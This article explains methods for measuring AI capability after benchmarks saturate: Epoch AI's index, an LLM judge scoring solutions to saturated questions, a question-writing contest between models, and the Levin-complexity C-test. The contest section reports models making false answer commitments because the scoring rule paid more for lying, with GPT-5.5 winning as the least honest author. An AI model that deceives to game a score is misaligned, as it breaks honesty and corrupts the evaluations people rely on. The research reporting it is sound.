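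The scale stays continuous because B has an informative score on both benchmarks. If B had answered 999 of 1,000 questions correctly on the old benchmark, one more mistake would have lowered the estimated ability of B, and of every later model linked through B, by 0.7 units. A new benchmark therefore has to come into use before the old one saturates. The old one still helps to separate earlier models, but the scale can show progress among the strongest models only as long as people keep adding harder tests.

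Epoch AI turns these units into an index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as a thermometer is set by the freezing and boiling points of water, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a large survey of academic papers that uses the index. A model at 160 is half as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 is of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the zero is arbitrary.

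Ho and colleagues found that estimated capabilities have grown in a straight line over time, even though their method doesn't use dates. This regularity helps detect a sudden acceleration, but the straightness depends on the choice of unit. If we replaced each ability a with eᵃ and each difficulty d with eᵈ, the chance of success would be eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵈ), which gives the same predictions. But the abilities of A, B and C would be 1, 7.4 and 55 instead of 0, 2 and 4, and the straight line would become an exponential curve. We can't tell from the scores which is the true shape of progress.

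Faults in the questions that people wrote also distort the index. If the old benchmark's answer key is wrong on 10% of questions and models' mistakes never match the key's wrong answers, A scores 45% instead of 50% and B scores 79% instead of 88%. B's lead shrinks from 2 units to 1.54, which reduces C's lead over A to 3.54 even if the new benchmark is flawless. All later models linked through B have the same error.

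The index also depends on which abilities its benchmarks test. *Frontier Lag* lists five groups of benchmarks behind it: coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with tools. An ability that none of these benchmarks test can't affect the index. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at writing can also get the same score as one that is fairly good at both.

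*Frontier Lag* repeated part of its analysis with the Artificial Analysis index, and the results for its first two hypotheses were in the same direction as in the original analysis. The two indices may still share errors, since both depend on tests that people helped to design.

### Reading ability from questions that every model solves

Developers might be able to get more information from old tests instead of adding harder ones. In the October 2026 study *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a language model judge compared correct solutions to easy questions. For each half-year, the researchers selected questions that the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They then tested whether the judge's comparisons of new and old models on these questions predicted the new models' ability on the remaining questions.

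For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed each new model was only as good as the average model of the previous half-year. Since new models are usually better, a baseline that added the normal half-yearly improvement would probably have been harder to beat. But the judge's assessments do seem to reflect something about the quality of the solutions, because predictions based only on the solutions' length and style were not significantly better than the baseline.

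Much of this information was in the models' reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Companies often don't publish the full reasoning of their leading models, so this could be a serious limitation. Still, with the reasoning hidden for every model, the method beat the baseline on coding for all six closed models in the study, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

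The largest errors were in mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared and the judge underestimated five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simple formula, an error of 2.5 units means predicting a 50% success rate on questions that the model solves 92% of the time. Removing the reasoning text only about halved the squared error, so longer solutions were not the only cause. The method did no better than the baseline in four of the ten half-year periods tested in mathematics and science.

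The method therefore works best when new models resemble old ones. But a new kind of model is more likely to make a large, unexpected jump in ability, which is when developers most need an accurate estimate.

### Models that test each other's limits

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* that absolute scales are bound to run into trouble above human level, because examiners may not know which tasks are both hard and possible to check. They propose instead a contest in which models try to write questions that separate the other models. Unlike the critique method described earlier, the contest doesn't require anyone to decide which answer is right.

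In each round, one model writes a yes/no question and secretly commits to an answer. Five other models then state the probability that the committed answer is "yes", and their forecasts get a Brier score. The model that wrote the question scores more when the five probabilities are further apart, measured for example by their variance.

| Question | Probabilities of "yes" | Variance |
|---|---|---|
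| Too easy | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Based on the author's private coin toss | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Hard for some of the models | 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.057 |

A model gains nothing by writing a question that every model can answer. Asking about private information doesn't help either, as long as the other models recognise that they can only guess.

*How to Measure Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, a post based on the paper, reports a trial with 11 models from five companies. In one version the models wrote questions in English, and in the other they wrote short programs whose output was the answer. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 came top in both versions and GPT-4o-mini came last. The scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on existing benchmarks. However, the models varied widely in strength, and the English version could not reliably separate many models with neighbouring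 scores.

The scoring rule also rewarded lying. In the program version, authors committed to the program's real output 87% of the time, but false commitments earned 2.4 times as much as honest ones. The winner, GPT-5.5, was the least honest author. Claude Opus 4.8, which committed honestly 97.5% of the time and usually added comments explaining its programs, placed lower than the researchers had expected.

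The solvers therefore had to predict the author as well as the answer. One model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". In a later trial, where solvers could see who had written each question, some of them used the author's past behaviour to predict its next commitment. A model could then improve its score by becoming a better liar without getting better at programming or mathematics, although guessing what another model will do may well require intelligence, and Han and colleagues expect this skill to correlate with other abilities.

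In the program version, the organisers could run each program and reject false commitments. For questions in English, they can't identify false commitments without someone who knows the answer, and the contest was supposed to remove the need for such a person.

### Difficulty calculated from the rule

Hernández-Orallo (2026) is more optimistic about absolute scales. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, he presents C-test ONE, a test whose difficulty can be calculated before any model has tried it. The test updates one that he and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. The model sees the start of a sequence and has to continue it, as in many intelligence tests.

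To solve such a problem, the model has to find the rule behind the sequence. Imagine a computer that searches blindly through all possible rules, written as strings of binary digits. There are 2^ℓ rules of length ℓ. If the computer runs each of them for τ steps, the search takes 2^ℓ × τ steps. The difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of this number:

difficulty = ℓ + log₂ τ.

A 10-bit rule that needs 32 steps has a difficulty of 10 + log₂ 32 = 15 bits, which corresponds to 32,768 steps of searching. Each extra bit doubles the search. If several rules produce the right continuation, the difficulty is the lowest of their totals. This quantity is called Levin complexity, after the mathematician Leonid Levin.

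The sequence must also have only one reasonable continuation. Hernández-Orallo gives a, b, b, c, c as an example that the original test would reject, because two rules of similar length fit it.

| Rule | First six letters |
|---|---|
| Write the nth letter n times | a, b, b, c, c, **c** |
| Write "a" once, then every other letter twice | a, b, b, c, c, **d** |

If a test asks for the next letter in "a, b, b, c, c", a model that answers "c" and a model that answers "d" have both found a sensible rule, so the test can't fairly mark either wrong. Showing a sixth letter would rule out one of the two rules. The rule "write 'a' once, then each later letter twice, but put 'z' in sixth place" also fits the first five letters, but it isn't a serious rival because the exception makes it longer.

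The 1998 test measured the length of rules on a very simple artificial computer, which contained no information about days, countries or chemical elements. The new test uses a language model, Qwen3-14B, as its reference. The rule is now a hint in English, and its length is its total surprisal under Qwen3-14B, given the start of the sequence. The number of steps is the number of tokens the model processes.

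One question in the test alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, starting with "1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday". The model sees 13 terms, including four of the five basic tastes, and has to continue with the fifth, "umami". Without a hint, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet". The 30.8-bit hint "basic tastes" didn't help, but with the 31.6-bit hint "5 basic tastes", the model answered correctly after 1,184 tokens. The difficulty is therefore 31.6 + log₂ 1,184 = 41.8 bits.

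This example also shows how a weak model can help set questions for a stronger one. Qwen3-14B couldn't solve the problem unaided, but it could confirm that the hint produced the right terms.

### Results and the mostly unsolved range

Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote 151 sequences. Of these, 107 had a rule that gave the same terms each time, and 71 of those also had no serious rival rule. Qwen3-14B could continue 51 of the 71 correctly with a suitable hint or no hint. Twelve language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Sol, then tried to give the next five terms of each sequence, with three attempts per question.

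Calculated difficulty correlated at −0.79 with the models' average success, so the models usually did worse on questions with more bits. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. For the ten models that Epoch AI's index covers, this ability had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the index.

GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest question has 380 bits. The range between them is meant to leave room for stronger models, but it contains only ten questions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of these on most of its attempts. For seven of the ten, none of the six strongest models did so. Because there are so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in this range runs from 3% to 56%, so the true rate could be above one third.

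The results also depend on the reference model. Hernández-Orallo repeated the calculations with two others.

| Reference model | Questions | Correlation with success | GPT-5.6 Sol falls below one third at | Hardest question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 190 bits | 380 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | 178 bits | 187 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 283 bits | 190 bits |

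With Qwen3-8B as the reference model, the unsolved range disappears, because GPT-5.6 Sol's curve would fall below one third only beyond the hardest question. With Phi-4-reasoning, the range is nine bits wide. Test makers may therefore need stronger reference models as the tested models improve. A reference model also can't be scored fairly on its own test, because it has already continued every question correctly during certification.

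The twelve tested models ranked in nearly the same order with each of the three reference models, and the abilities measured with different reference models were roughly proportional. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B. This resembles converting miles to kilometres, where the unit changes but zero stays the same. If the pattern holds in larger tests, the C-test would have a natural zero, unlike chess ratings and Epoch AI's index.

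### What a bit of difficulty means

The calculated difficulty is only an upper limit, because nobody can try every possible hint. In the question about tastes, two hints with fewer bits were never tested. Neither mentioned tastes, and both probably would have failed. For harder questions, a short hint may be much easier to miss. A question rated at 380 bits could have a simple rule that neither Gemini 3.6 Flash nor Qwen3-14B found but a stronger model might find immediately.

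The bits also don't measure how much computation the tested models use. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate is two thirds at 129 bits, where a blind search could take 2¹²⁹ steps, or about 7 × 10³⁸. The model had a budget of 16,000 tokens, so it must have used its knowledge to guess likely rules. Ten more bits would make the blind search about 1,000 times longer, but they don't necessarily require 1,000 times as much computation from a language model. Hernández-Orallo leaves experiments on the relation between measured ability and computing power to future work.

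The number of steps has hardly mattered so far. It can add at most about 13.6 bits in this test, and on the harder half of the questions, including it changes the correlation with success by no more than 0.02. A simpler measure, the number of bits needed to describe the whole sequence to a model that hasn't seen any of it, had a correlation of −0.69. The test has too few questions to establish that the full formula is better.

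All the questions are sequences in English and mostly draw on Western culture, so a high score may not carry over to other kinds of work. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to games, where the steps needed to carry out a solution might matter more. It is less clear how to apply the method to work with no single right answer, since the test accepts only questions with one reasonable continuation.

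The correlation with Epoch AI's index is limited support for the C-test. The index depends on human-written questions, so the correlation shows only that the C-test agrees fairly well with existing tests on ten existing models, not that it remains accurate where those tests stop working. A better check would be to publish a much larger set of difficulties now and wait for stronger models. If the scale is sound, those models should generally solve the 200-bit questions before the 350-bit ones.
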